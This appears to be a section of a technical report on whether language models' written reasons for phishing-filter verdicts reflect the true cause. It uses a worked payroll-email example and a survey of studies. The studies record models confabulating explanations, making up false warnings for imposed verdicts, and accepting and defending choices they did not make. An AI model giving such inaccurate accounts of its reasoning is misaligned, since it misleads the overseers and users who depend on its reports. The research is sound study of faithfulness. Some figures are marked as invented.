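A threshold of 95% would have let the payroll notice through. Chakravorty and colleagues suggest this threshold as one way to stop flagging marketing emails. It would let through a harmless weekend sale email, which their two classifiers scored at 92.81% and 90.25%. It would also let through their sample phishing email, which threatened to delete the reader's account and asked for a password and credit card details. That email scored 94.09% on one classifier and 81.37% on the other.

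The threshold is part of the cause of every flag, but it isn't a driver, because it isn't in the input. It affects how many features could have changed the verdict. For its removal to reverse the verdict, the payroll footer had to add at least 1.45 to the gap between the two labels' scores. If an email scores 0.52, a feature only has to add 0.08, so removing almost any mildly suspicious feature would be enough. An explanation could correctly name one of these features yet falsely suggest that it was especially important. A better one would say that the score was 0.52 and the threshold 0.5, which the model can't do unless someone gives it those numbers.

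Many of the false alarms that Toth and colleagues recorded may have been borderline. They had a language model write six new versions of each email, varying the length and whether the organisations named were real. When given only the subject and body, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "phishing" for all seven versions of just two valid emails, which account for 14 of its 398 false positives. The other 384 came from emails with at least one version that it did not label as phishing.

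Chance can also decide the label. Some systems choose the model's next token at random according to its probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. It divides the gap between the two labels' scores, so the probability of writing "phishing" becomes:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

For the payroll notice, whose gap is 1.45, this gives a phishing probability of 0.81 at a temperature of 1, 0.95 at 0.5 and 0.67 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability approaches 1. At a temperature of 1, an email with a phishing probability of only 0.3 would still be labeled phishing in 30% of runs, although a threshold of 0.5 would always let it through. Nothing in the email explains why one run flagged it and another didn't. A faithful reason would have to mention the random draw, but when the model writes its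 reason, its input includes the label that was drawn and not the label's probability.

A very low temperature removes most of this variation. Desolda and colleagues ran their test without link data five times at a temperature of 0.0001 and got between 91 and 110 errors each time. The labels did not differ significantly between runs, but the probabilities in one run were lower than in the others. Even with similar totals, the model may have flagged different genuine emails in each run.

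## How the reason is written once the verdict is fixed

A flag decided by a random draw gets a written reason like any other flag. Whether that reason names the real cause depends partly on whether the system produces the verdict or the reason first, and partly on what information is available when it writes the reason.

### Four ways to produce a reason

The payroll notice could get its reason through any of four arrangements.

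| Arrangement | Steps | Can the reason affect the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then reason | The model reads the email, writes the label, then writes a reason | No |
| Reason, then verdict | The model reads the email, writes out its reasoning, then writes the label | Yes, but it may not |
| A second model explains the first | One model labels the email, and another receives the label and some information about the email and writes the reason | No |
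| Attributions turned into prose | One model labels the email, a program estimates how much each part of the email contributed, and a template or language model turns the estimates into a sentence | No |

The payroll example uses the first arrangement. The probability of any particular answer then has two factors:

p(label, reason | email) = p(label | email) × p(reason | email, label)

The footer affected the first factor by raising the probability of "phishing" to 0.81. The model then sampled the reason from the second factor.

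Suppose that after the label "phishing" the model cites the link in 70% of runs, the bank details in 25% and the footer in 5% (invented figures). These percentages are the same whether the footer caused the model to write the label or a researcher typed it in, because the model continues from the same text in both cases. They would change if the researcher typed "genuine" instead.

The reason could still be faithful. The email remains in the input, and whatever made the footer count against it remains in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A model could have learned to report the features that raised its own score. But nothing in the procedure requires that, and the text that models learn from probably contains far more warnings about deceptive links than about bulk-mail footers.

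A model's earlier answer can have a large effect on what it writes next. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and then asked for a final answer. They left the first answer visible in some runs and replaced it with "xx" in others. Hiding the first answer raised the rate at which the model changed it from 13.1% to 32.5%, with the same questions and advice. The experiment measured answers, not explanations, but a visible verdict could plausibly also make a model more likely to write reasons that support it.

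Putting the reason first changes the two factors:

p(reason, label | email) = p(reason | email) × p(label | email, reason)

Reasoning that focuses on the link can now push the label towards "phishing". The link would then be a real cause of the verdict, even if it would not have mattered without the reasoning. But the email is still in the input when the model writes the label, so the footer can raise the score without appearing in the reasoning. It can also affect the reasoning, for example by making the model begin with "this looks suspicious" and then list whatever suspicious features it finds.

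Many current models combine the two orders by reasoning at length, giving the verdict, and then writing a short reason for the reader. The short reason still comes after the verdict and may leave out part of the earlier reasoning. The next section describes experiments that edit the input, which can test how much the order matters in practice.

A second model that received only the payroll notice and the label would be in the same position as the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, who had to predict what had influenced a judgement they had not made. It would probably give the link as the reason. But a second model's explanation isn't necessarily worse than a self-explanation. If the second model also received accurate information about what raised the score, it could name the footer when the first model would not.

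Attributions are one source of such information. Suppose a program divides the 1.45 gap between the two labels' scores into 1.5 for the footer, 0.4 for the link, 0.3 for the bank details, 0.2 for the urgent wording and −0.95 for everything else (these figures are also invented). A template could turn the largest number into "The bulk-mail footer counted most against this email". A language model could write something more helpful from the same numbers, but it might still emphasise the link. Such explanations can therefore be wrong because the estimates are poor or because the prose does not follow them.

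In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) used a version of APOLLO's warning prompt that names a feature and asks a language model to explain it. They chose the features themselves. For the last step, a program could instead give the prompt the feature with the largest estimated contribution. They also recommend that working systems check the generated text with ordinary code, for example by testing whether the web address it describes matches the one in the email. This check would catch invented details, but it would not reject the payroll reason, because what that reason says about the link is true.

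### Deferred commitment

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses "deferred commitment" for the error of taking a model's later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or the reason for it existed earlier.

He demonstrates the error with a guessing game, which he ran on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option it had chosen, the answers from different runs were spread across all ten. The model had not chosen an option before the question. Every run had the same text up to that point, and the text determines the model's internal state, so the model could not have already chosen option 3 in one run and option 7 in another.

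In a comparison where the text stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability when asked. They can evidently keep track of a secret choice if there is one.

Shkolnikov also had the model pick an option by random sampling and left the result in the text. The model's later answers agreed with that option in about 99% of cases. Its explanations matched the option too, although random sampling had determined the choice. When the text already contained a secret choice and a reason for it, the models gave that reason.

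When a random draw leads a model to flag an email, the model is likely to defend the label as though the evidence had favoured it.

The payroll notice is different because the footer had raised the score before the model wrote the label. The flag therefore had a cause that a reason written later could correctly identify. Shkolnikov's argument allows for this, but it rules out treating the reason as evidence of its own accuracy. To find out whether the footer caused the flag, someone has to change the footer and see whether the verdict changes.

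### Reasons for verdicts the model did not reach

Imposing a wrong label is the most direct way to see how the label affects the reason. Desolda and colleagues needed a false alarm for their user study, but APOLLO correctly judged their genuine email from Facebook to be genuine. They therefore made it write a reason for the opposite verdict, using the prompt that supplies a feature to explain. The feature they chose was a real but harmless mismatch between a link's visible text and its destination. The model used at that stage, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote that a link labelled "protect your account" "points to a different, suspicious website".

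In a follow-up study, Cau and colleagues, several of whom had worked on APOLLO, extended the test to 13 language models. They asked the models to write warnings about two phishing emails and a genuine email from Facebook. As before, the prompt told the model which feature to explain. If a warning was incoherent or contained made-up details, they tried again, up to three times.

The researchers left two of the models, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, out of the study because they could not get either one to explain the false positive. They don't describe what these models wrote instead. The models may have recognised that the email was genuine or failed for some other reason.

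The two selected models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the warnings. Claude wrote that attackers use this trick to make people think they are going to Facebook when they are not. Llama printed the real Facebook address in full and called it "an imitation of the original Facebook link". Both warnings were false, because the link did lead to Facebook. An accurate description of a harmless feature gives little support for an alarming warning, so a model that has to write such a warning is under pressure to misdescribe the feature.

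Cau and colleagues also asked the models for counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have made the email safe. These explanations predict how an edit would affect the verdict, which in principle is what a faithful explanation should do. But the models wrote the predictions from a feature name and a template. The procedure did not include running the changed email through a classifier, and the Facebook email had no phishing verdict for the change to reverse.

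None of these texts explains a decision the model made. APOLLO had classified the email as genuine, and in the follow-up the researchers set their platform to show a warning regardless. The warnings are therefore not unfaithful explanations of false positives, however readers reacted to them. They are evidence only that several models can write a confident case for a phishing verdict when the instructions supply the verdict and the feature. The refusals show that not every model does so on request.

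### Steering a model to a wrong answer

A model asked to give its reasoning first may already have settled on an answer internally, even though the text doesn't yet contain a label for the reasoning to justify. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from a description, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

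Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the final colon, before any reasoning, Cox and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used 500 questions of each kind to find a direction that separated the two answers:

w = average activation before a "yes" − average activation before a "no"

They then took new questions and measured how closely the activation pointed in this direction. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Every model reached at least 0.98 for anachronisms and social judgements. The range was 0.81 to 0.96 for sport and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic, the task on which written reasoning generally helped most. So outside logic, the answer was largely predictable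 before the model wrote any reasoning.

Even when a model's answer is in place before it writes its reasoning, the reasoning can still change that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed.

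To find out whether the direction influenced the answer, they added a multiple of it to the activations at every token after the prompt:

new activation = old activation + α × w

Here α sets the strength and direction of the push. When a model had answered a question correctly, pushing it towards the wrong answer changed its answer more often than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to w.

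GPT-5-mini then sorted the reasoning given with the wrong answers by whether its statements were true and whether the answer followed from them. The table shows the results for 200 randomly chosen cases.

| Category | Statements | Does the answer follow? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | At least one false | Yes | 47 |
| Non-entailment | All true | No | 40 |
| Hallucination | At least one false | No | 108 |
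| Sound reasoning | All true | Yes | 5 |

In one case of confabulation, a model supported its answer to a sports question by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In a case of non-entailment, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall but concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Cox and colleagues say the five "sound" cases were mistakes by GPT-5-mini. When it sorted the same 200 cases again, it gave 81.5% of them the same category as before.

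More than half the cases were hallucination, and that share tended to rise as the push got stronger. Much of the text therefore looks like a breakdown in reasoning rather than a skilful defence of the imposed answer. Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation is different, because the model has to choose a false statement that supports the wrong answer.

The experiment has two other important limits. First, the push also acted on the tokens of the model's final answer, so it may sometimes have forced that answer without changing any earlier belief. This could account for some of the non-entailment. Second, the push had almost no effect on the answers of GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer during the written reasoning. If so, a filter built on one of them might be less prone to this problem.

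Cox and colleagues' categories would also miss the payroll reason. Both of its statements are true and give some support to the verdict, so GPT-5-mini might well have classified it as sound. They expected no sound reasoning among the wrong answers, because valid reasoning from true statements cannot reach a false conclusion. But warning signs in an email only make phishing more likely, so a model can argue from true statements to a wrong verdict without any visible flaw. This report counts such a case as confabulation if the verdict had another cause.

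### Telling a model that it made the other choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a simpler method. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of chatbot responses, chose the better one in each pair, and explained why. Wu then told them they had preferred the other one ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked them to elaborate. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen response B and called response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told it had preferred A, it wrote that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant".

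Most models did better than that. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. But the first answer and its reasons were still in the conversation, so a model could spot the error by rereading them.

Wu therefore repeated the test with only a label as the first answer. Four models accepted the error significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although it could still read its original choice. Six models detected the error almost every time in both versions, and one accepted it less often without the reasons. Wu concludes that some models compare the claim superficially with their earlier text, while others go back to the responses themselves. Either way, an objection shows that a model can read the conversation, but it doesn't show that the model knows why it made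 its choice.

Social pressure can also easily change a verdict. In a separate condition, Wu correctly told the models which response they had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of changing the answer was 91.4%. These models knowingly switched rather than mistaking someone else's choice for their own, so a reason written afterward may be a reason for the new answer.

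The rates depend on the set-up. Wu used one wording for the false claim and one kind of task, and removed DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning, which might have helped the model remember its choice. GPT-4o-mini labelled which replies counted as acceptance, though its labels matched a second model's on 95.8% of the relevant cases.

People behave in a similar way. In Nisbett and Wilson's stockings experiment, shoppers chose among four identical pairs and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. According to Wu, none of them mentioned position, and they cited differences that did not exist. Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped them. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail a choice they had not made. In Wu's similar study of text, 50 people compared chatbot responses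 and missed 91% of 200 swaps. In 21% of the swaps, the person's justification drew on the response they had rejected. In another 34.5%, it still matched the response they had originally chosen, so people who accepted a false choice sometimes kept their original reasons.

An email filter could recreate Wu's experiment by accident. Suppose a separate program flags the payroll notice, and an analyst asks the language model, "Why did you flag this?" Some models would object that they hadn't flagged it, and others would supply a reason anyway. Keeping the model's original verdict and reasoning in the conversation should make the error easier to notice, but that reasoning may not faithfully explain how the model reached its verdict.

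### Fixing the evidence before the preference

If a label can shape the reason, one remedy is to make the model commit to its evidence before it states a preference. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this on five open-weight models that judged which of two summaries was better. The labels in this experiment showed whether a language model or a traditional program had written each summary, not which summary the judge preferred.

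In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. Two people who checked 100 pairs considered 94 and 92 of them ties. Each judge saw the pairs without labels, with true labels and with flipped labels, among other conditions. It worked in one of three ways. The first was to give a verdict and a brief explanation. The second was to evaluate the summaries by accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third was a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps:

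1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the same four criteria and quotes the passages that support them. It may not give a verdict.
2. The notes are now locked, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes.
3. The scores are combined into a verdict, with a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

The results for Gemma-2-9B illustrate the general pattern. The table shows how many times in 1,000 comparisons the model chose the first summary, with ties in brackets.

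| Method | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with brief explanation | 540 (0) | 1,000 (0) | 800 (0) |
| Criteria | 97 (840) | 680 (215) | 683 (210) |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 34 (937) | 39 (925) | 39 (923) |

With the first two methods, showing labels changed the verdicts a great deal. But the judges were not simply following the labels, because flipping them did not move Gemma's verdicts in the opposite direction. By Tapwal and colleagues' measure, judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation hardly moved towards the flipped labels. The experiment doesn't fully explain why the presence of labels affected their verdicts.

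Proof-Before-Preference kept the verdicts nearly constant. With this method, judges that were shown flipped labels and then the true ones revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% for judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation.

Some of this stability comes from the judge calling nearly everything a tie, which leaves little room for a label to sway it. Ties were usually the right answer here, which is to the method's credit, but the test is weaker evidence about cases where one answer is clearly better. A spam filter also has to decide whether an email reaches the inbox, so it can't answer "tie" unless someone is available to review the uncertain cases.

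The criteria alone gave much less protection. When the labels were true, they moved the verdicts even more under the criteria than under the simple method. Tapwal and colleagues describe the criteria as coming before the decision, but in the prompt they print, they ask for the verdict first and the explanation second. If the judges followed that format, they had no written reasoning to base the verdict on, and the comparison is weak evidence on whether reasoning first would help.

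Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations in cases where the verdict had stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, called an embedding, and measured how far apart the two embeddings were:

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The average distance was about 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. This would be strong evidence that labels can change a reason without changing the verdict, but distances this large are hard to believe. By the formula, a distance of 0.78 means a cosine similarity of −0.56, so the embeddings would point in largely opposite directions, which would be surprising for two explanations of the same verdict on the same pair of summaries. In their tests with added wordiness, the distances were only 0.14 to 0.18 for judges that gave a verdict and a brief explanation. They report no confidence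 intervals and acknowledge that their measures of explanations depend on the scoring method.

An evidence-first filter would first quote each feature of the payroll notice, without saying whether the email was phishing. It would then score each feature, and a program would add the scores and compare the total with a threshold. If the footer scored 3 and removing it brought the total below the threshold, anyone could see that the footer had caused the flag. The explanation could then come directly from the sum.

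This is only a partial guarantee, because the program's arithmetic can be inspected but the scores still come from a language model. If the footer made the model lean towards "phishing" from the start, as experiments by Cox and colleagues suggest it could, the model might give the link a high score to match. The explanation would be correct that the link's score decided the verdict, but it would leave out the footer's influence on that score.

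Evidence-first prompting also creates a different classifier. It might leave the footer off its list, score it at zero, and let the payroll notice through. That would be better for the university, but it would not show why the original model flagged the email. The method is therefore less useful for investigating a past false alarm than for building a filter whose verdicts are easier to explain.

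### From imposed verdicts to ordinary false alarms

When a model flags the payroll notice on its own, its reason is more likely to be faithful than the forced warning about Facebook was. In the Facebook case, the model's processing of the email had led to "genuine", so it had no basis for the phishing verdict to report. With the payroll notice, its processing of the footer led to "phishing", and the results of that processing are still available when it writes the reason. The experiments with imposed answers don't show how often a model uses those results.

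For the same reason, their rates don't transfer to a model explaining its own false positive. Wu's results don't show that such a model has at most a 1.5% or a 51.7% chance of making up a reason, because it has no false claim to detect. The two refusals in the study by Cau and colleagues also don't suggest that those models would refuse to give a reason after flagging a genuine email themselves. Cox and colleagues pushed models away from their own correct answers, and suggest that others study cases where a model's own early answer is wrong.

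The general point about sampling still applies to any filter that writes the label first. The reason depends on the label as well as the email, and the model can write a fluent reason for either label. The forced warnings and the accepted false choices confirm that a model can do this even when the verdict was not its own. A convincing reason is therefore weak evidence that the model reported the cause of its verdict, whether or not anyone interfered with the verdict.

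False statements may be less common in ordinary false alarms than in these experiments. A model defending an answer that contradicts the facts often needs to invent something, such as a basketball career for Messi. The payroll notice contains enough real warning signs for a model to write a persuasive reason without stating anything false.

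## Testing the reason by editing the email

By citing the urgent wording and the link, the payroll reason implies that the classifier would have rated a calmer notice with a straightforward link as safer. Anyone who can rerun the classifier can test this by rewriting the notice that way. Checking the reason against the original email can't show that it is unfaithful, because both of its statements are true.

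### Four edits to the payroll notice

A counterfactual edit changes one or more features of an email and leaves the rest alone. The table uses invented probabilities to show what four such edits might do to the payroll notice.

| Edit | Probability of phishing | Drop | Verdict | Does the reason cite this feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | | Phishing | |
| Remove the urgent wording | 0.79 | 0.02 | Phishing | Yes |
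| Make the link's text match its destination | 0.77 | 0.04 | Phishing | Yes |
| Remove the request to confirm bank details | 0.72 | 0.09 | Phishing | No |
| Remove the bulk-mail footer | 0.34 | 0.47 | Genuine | No |

Only removing the footer reverses the verdict. The two features cited in the reason have the smallest effects, and deleting a few harmless lines might change the probability as much.

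If the effects on the model's raw scores add together, a payroll provider that fixed both the wording and the link would lower the probability only to about 0.75. Removing the bank request as well would lower it to 0.64, still above the threshold.

### Inserting words

Researchers have mostly tested explanations by adding words. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova et al., 2023) introduced the usual procedure, which is to insert a word or short phrase into an input and rerun the model. If the predicted label changes, the insertion caused the change, so the explanation of the new label should mention it. The explanation counts as unfaithful if it contains none of the inserted words.

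In one of their examples, a model had to decide how two sentences were related. One described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the other was "A tall person in a suit". The model labelled the pair neutral, meaning neither sentence settled whether the other was true. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model labelled the pair contradictory. Its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

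They tested T5-base, a small language model that they had trained to give labels and explanations, on three datasets. For each input they tried four positions and four candidate insertions at each, using both random adjectives or adverbs and phrases from a second model trained to find label-changing edits. The headline figure is a product:

share of inputs with an unfaithful explanation = share whose label changed × share of those whose explanation omitted the insertion

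The worst result, on common-sense questions, was 67.45% × 87.54%, or about 59%. The highest figures on the other two datasets were 37.04% and 51.90%.

These figures depend on how hard the researchers search for an insertion that changes the label, so they do not estimate how often the models' explanations are unfaithful in general. Sun notes that researchers cannot judge faithfulness from an insertion that leaves the label unchanged. Sun also counts an input against the model if even one insertion changes the label and the explanation omits the inserted word, so trying more insertions can raise the total but not lower it. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 20 random insertions per input, so its rates are not directly comparable with those of Atanasova and colleagues.

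A researcher would apply this test to an email filter by taking a genuine email that the filter lets through and inserting text until the filter flags it. The test then examines the reason for this new flag, whereas someone investigating the payroll notice wants to know why an unedited email was flagged. A model might mention a footer that the researcher had just added to one email but overlook a footer that was in another email from the start.

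Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the model's explanations to test whether the stated reasons were enough to produce the same label. In one task, the model had to say which of two sentences defied common sense. They replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation, which should have left the answer unchanged, but the answer changed in 22.7% to 40.3% of cases, depending on how they had trained the model. Removing the footer from the payroll notice is a similar test. The notice still has the urgent wording and misleading link given as the reason, but it scores only 0.34, so those features were not enough to cause the flag.

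### Measuring how far the probability moves

A model can easily pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The explanation will always mention the inserted word, but a reader won't learn which words mattered. The test also depends on whether the label changes, so an edit that moves a probability from 49% to 51% counts as important, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% doesn't.

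*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) introduced a correlational test to address both problems. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a follow-up by the same four researchers, applied it to 75 models. For each insertion they recorded a mention, which is 1 if the new explanation includes the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't, and a shift, which measures how much the label probabilities changed:

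shift = ½ × (sum over labels of |probability after − probability before|)

faithfulness = correlation between mention and shift

With two labels, the shift is the change in the probability of phishing. A model scores well by mentioning influential words more often than unimportant ones. A model that repeats the whole input gets no credit, because it mentions every word regardless of its effect.

The four payroll edits remove or correct features instead of adding words, but they can illustrate the calculation. The drops are 0.02, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.47, and the stated reason mentions only the first two features, so the correlation between the size of the drop and whether the feature is mentioned is −0.68. A reason that mentioned only the footer would score 0.99. A real test would need far more than four edits.

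Some companies do not reveal label probabilities, so Siegel and colleagues also tried a version of their correlational score that records only whether the label changed. Across their experiments, this version accounted for 92% of the variation in the original score, compared with 9% for the older insertion test.

Both correlational scores can fall when fewer insertions change the label, even if the explainer is no worse. Suppose an explainer mentions 60% of the insertions that change the label and 10% of those that don't (invented rates). If half of all insertions change the label, its correlation is 0.52. If only 1.4% do, as happened with one large model on the common-sense sentences, the correlation is 0.19. When influential words are rare, the scores depend mostly on avoiding unnecessary mentions, which favours models that write short explanations. To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues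 asked each model for explanations of several lengths and measured how well it separated influential from unimportant words across all of them. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

On this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family, and scores on all the measures rose with accuracy on the task. Large models still gave unfaithful explanations in some cases. Qwen2.5-72B read a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and was asked whether this implied that the man was outdoors. It gave a 99.8% probability to "neutral". After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave a 93.8% probability to "yes, it follows". It explained this answer by saying that the man was sweeping the ground, which was also true before the change.

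The trend with model size is encouraging, but it may not extend to false positives. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense tasks, a competent model's real reason is probably also the one people find most natural. A high score on these tasks is therefore as ambiguous as a high score on correctly flagged phishing emails.

### Editing whole concepts

Inserting single words is a crude way to test a payroll notice's footer, which is several lines long, or its link, which has both a text and a destination. Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025) instead edited whole concepts, such as a person's gender or a patient's vital signs. They used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question, rewrite the question with one concept removed or replaced, and judge which concepts the tested model's explanations presented as influential.

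Their method gives each concept two scores. Its causal effect is how far the edit changes the model's distribution of answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If there are two labels and an edit changes the probability of phishing from p to q, the formula is:

effect = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The other score is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across the concepts in a question. For the payroll notice, the effects are 0.001 for the wording, 0.005 for the link, 0.024 for the bank details and 0.527 for the footer. If the model always cites the wording and the link but never the bank details or the footer, the correlation is −0.61.

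Matton and colleagues did not assume access to the model's probabilities, so they estimated them by running each question 50 times. Because these estimates are noisy, the researchers fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model to the whole dataset. It assumes that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size, and uses the results from all the questions to improve the estimate for each one. This greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but makes the method less reliable for investigating a single false alarm. If footers hardly ever affect a filter's verdicts, the method will pull its estimate for one unusually influential footer towards the average.

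They tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table shows the average faithfulness, with 90% credible intervals in brackets. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, each interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
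| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, but these results show no sign that the more advanced models explain their decisions better. This does not necessarily contradict the trend Siegel and colleagues found. The social bias questions come from an earlier study designed to elicit decisions whose real reasons the models would not state, so the most natural explanation is often wrong.

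One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. Without the references to wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. The causal effect was 0.64 for wealth and 0.03 for what the men were doing, yet the explanations always cited what the men were doing and never gave wealth as a reason. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid such questions when they mention social identity. An email filter could likewise learn to be cautious about bank details, flag any email that mentions them, and then give the link as its reason.

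The medical questions are closer to email, because there is usually no embarrassing motive to hide. One described a young woman with anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asked how to treat her long term. Her mental state on arrival (alert and oriented) had the largest effect of any concept in the question on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but none of Claude's explanations cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

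### Does it help to explain first?

An obvious remedy is to have the model explain before it answers, so that the answer can depend on the written reasoning. Siegel and colleagues test whether an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer, which they distinguish from whether the answer depends on the explanation.

The tests give little support for the remedy. Atanasova and colleagues compared models whose explanations depended on the predicted label with models whose explanations did not. Neither kind was consistently more faithful, though the explanations written without the label were slightly less faithful in most cases. Those were small models trained in a particular way, so this is weak evidence about current ones. But Matton and colleagues had all three models reason before answering, and the models still left out influential concepts.

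Siegel and colleagues ran their models in both orders, explanation first and answer first, and found that the order affects the measurement. Models tend to be more confident in their answers after writing an explanation, so fewer edits have intermediate effects. If the payroll model first wrote a sentence about the misleading link, its probability might rise from 0.81 to 0.98. Removing the bank request would then have little visible effect, even if the request had made the model more likely to write that sentence.

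### Edits the model proposes itself

A tester can also check counterfactual explanations like the ones Cau and colleagues collected, such as "this email would have been safe if the link's text had matched its destination". The tester makes the edit and gives the new email to the same model in a fresh conversation, so the earlier verdict can't influence the new one. For the payroll notice, fixing the link gives 0.77, so the verdict doesn't change and the explanation is wrong.

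Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ran this test on seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). The models used two to four facts, such as age and education, to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, a house cost over $1.5 million, or a patient had heart disease. Each dataset had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run the models on all of them and find the smallest edit that would change each prediction.

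They asked for any edit that would change the prediction and, separately, for the smallest such edit. The table gives averages over the seven models. Overshoot is how much further an edit went than it needed to, as a share of the largest possible distance between two inputs. It includes only edits that changed the prediction.

| Task | Any edit: worked | Any edit: overshoot | Smallest edit: worked | Smallest edit: overshoot |
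|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 13% | 36.3% | 2% |
| House prices | 95.6% | 36% | 19.6% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 97.8% | 36% | 27.1% | 2% |

When the models could choose any edit, their edits nearly always changed the prediction but were often too drastic to reveal much. Asked how a house would have to differ to cost over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. This would be like replacing the payroll notice with a friendly note about lunch. When the models had to find the smallest edit, most of their answers didn't change the prediction.

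Mayne and colleagues considered other explanations for the failed edits. In the income task, 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt, so random variation was not the cause. In a separate test, o3 picked the closest of four options every time, so difficulty measuring distance couldn't explain all the failures either. In the 30 reasoning traces they read from a DeepSeek model, the model never tried to predict its own behaviour and wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. Telling it to predict its own behaviour step by step raised its success rate only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

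In September 2026, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues reported more favourable results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open-weight models to make minimal edits to film reviews and sentence pairs so that the models' own labels would change. Larger models succeeded much more often. On film reviews, the average success rate over three prompting methods rose from 4.2% for the smallest Llama model to 89.3% for the largest, and from 12.4% to 87.3% for Qwen models. On sentence pairs, it rose from 19.8% to 88.5% for Llama and from 51.4% to 93.6% for Qwen. Each doubling in model size came with an increase of about 12 percentage points.

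Several differences between the two studies help reconcile their results. Kalyvas and colleagues included models with as few as one billion parameters, while the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion. Kalyvas and colleagues also had no way to find the smallest edit that would have worked, so they measured only how similar the new text was to the old. Most importantly, it is obvious how to edit a film review to change its label. In the example in their prompts, a review that calls a film dull and predictable is rewritten to call it engaging and enjoyable. Any competent classifier would change its label in response, and anyone who understands film reviews could propose that edit without knowing anything about the model.

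For the payroll notice, an outsider would probably suggest fixing the link, and would be wrong.

Results also varied by prompting method. In 12 of 20 combinations of dataset and model, the success rate was highest when the original verdict stayed in the conversation while the model wrote its edit. In another version, the model first listed the words that had caused its label and could then change only those. Its edits were closer to the evidence human annotators had marked, but they did not succeed more consistently. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such edits can look like better explanations while reflecting the model's behaviour less well.

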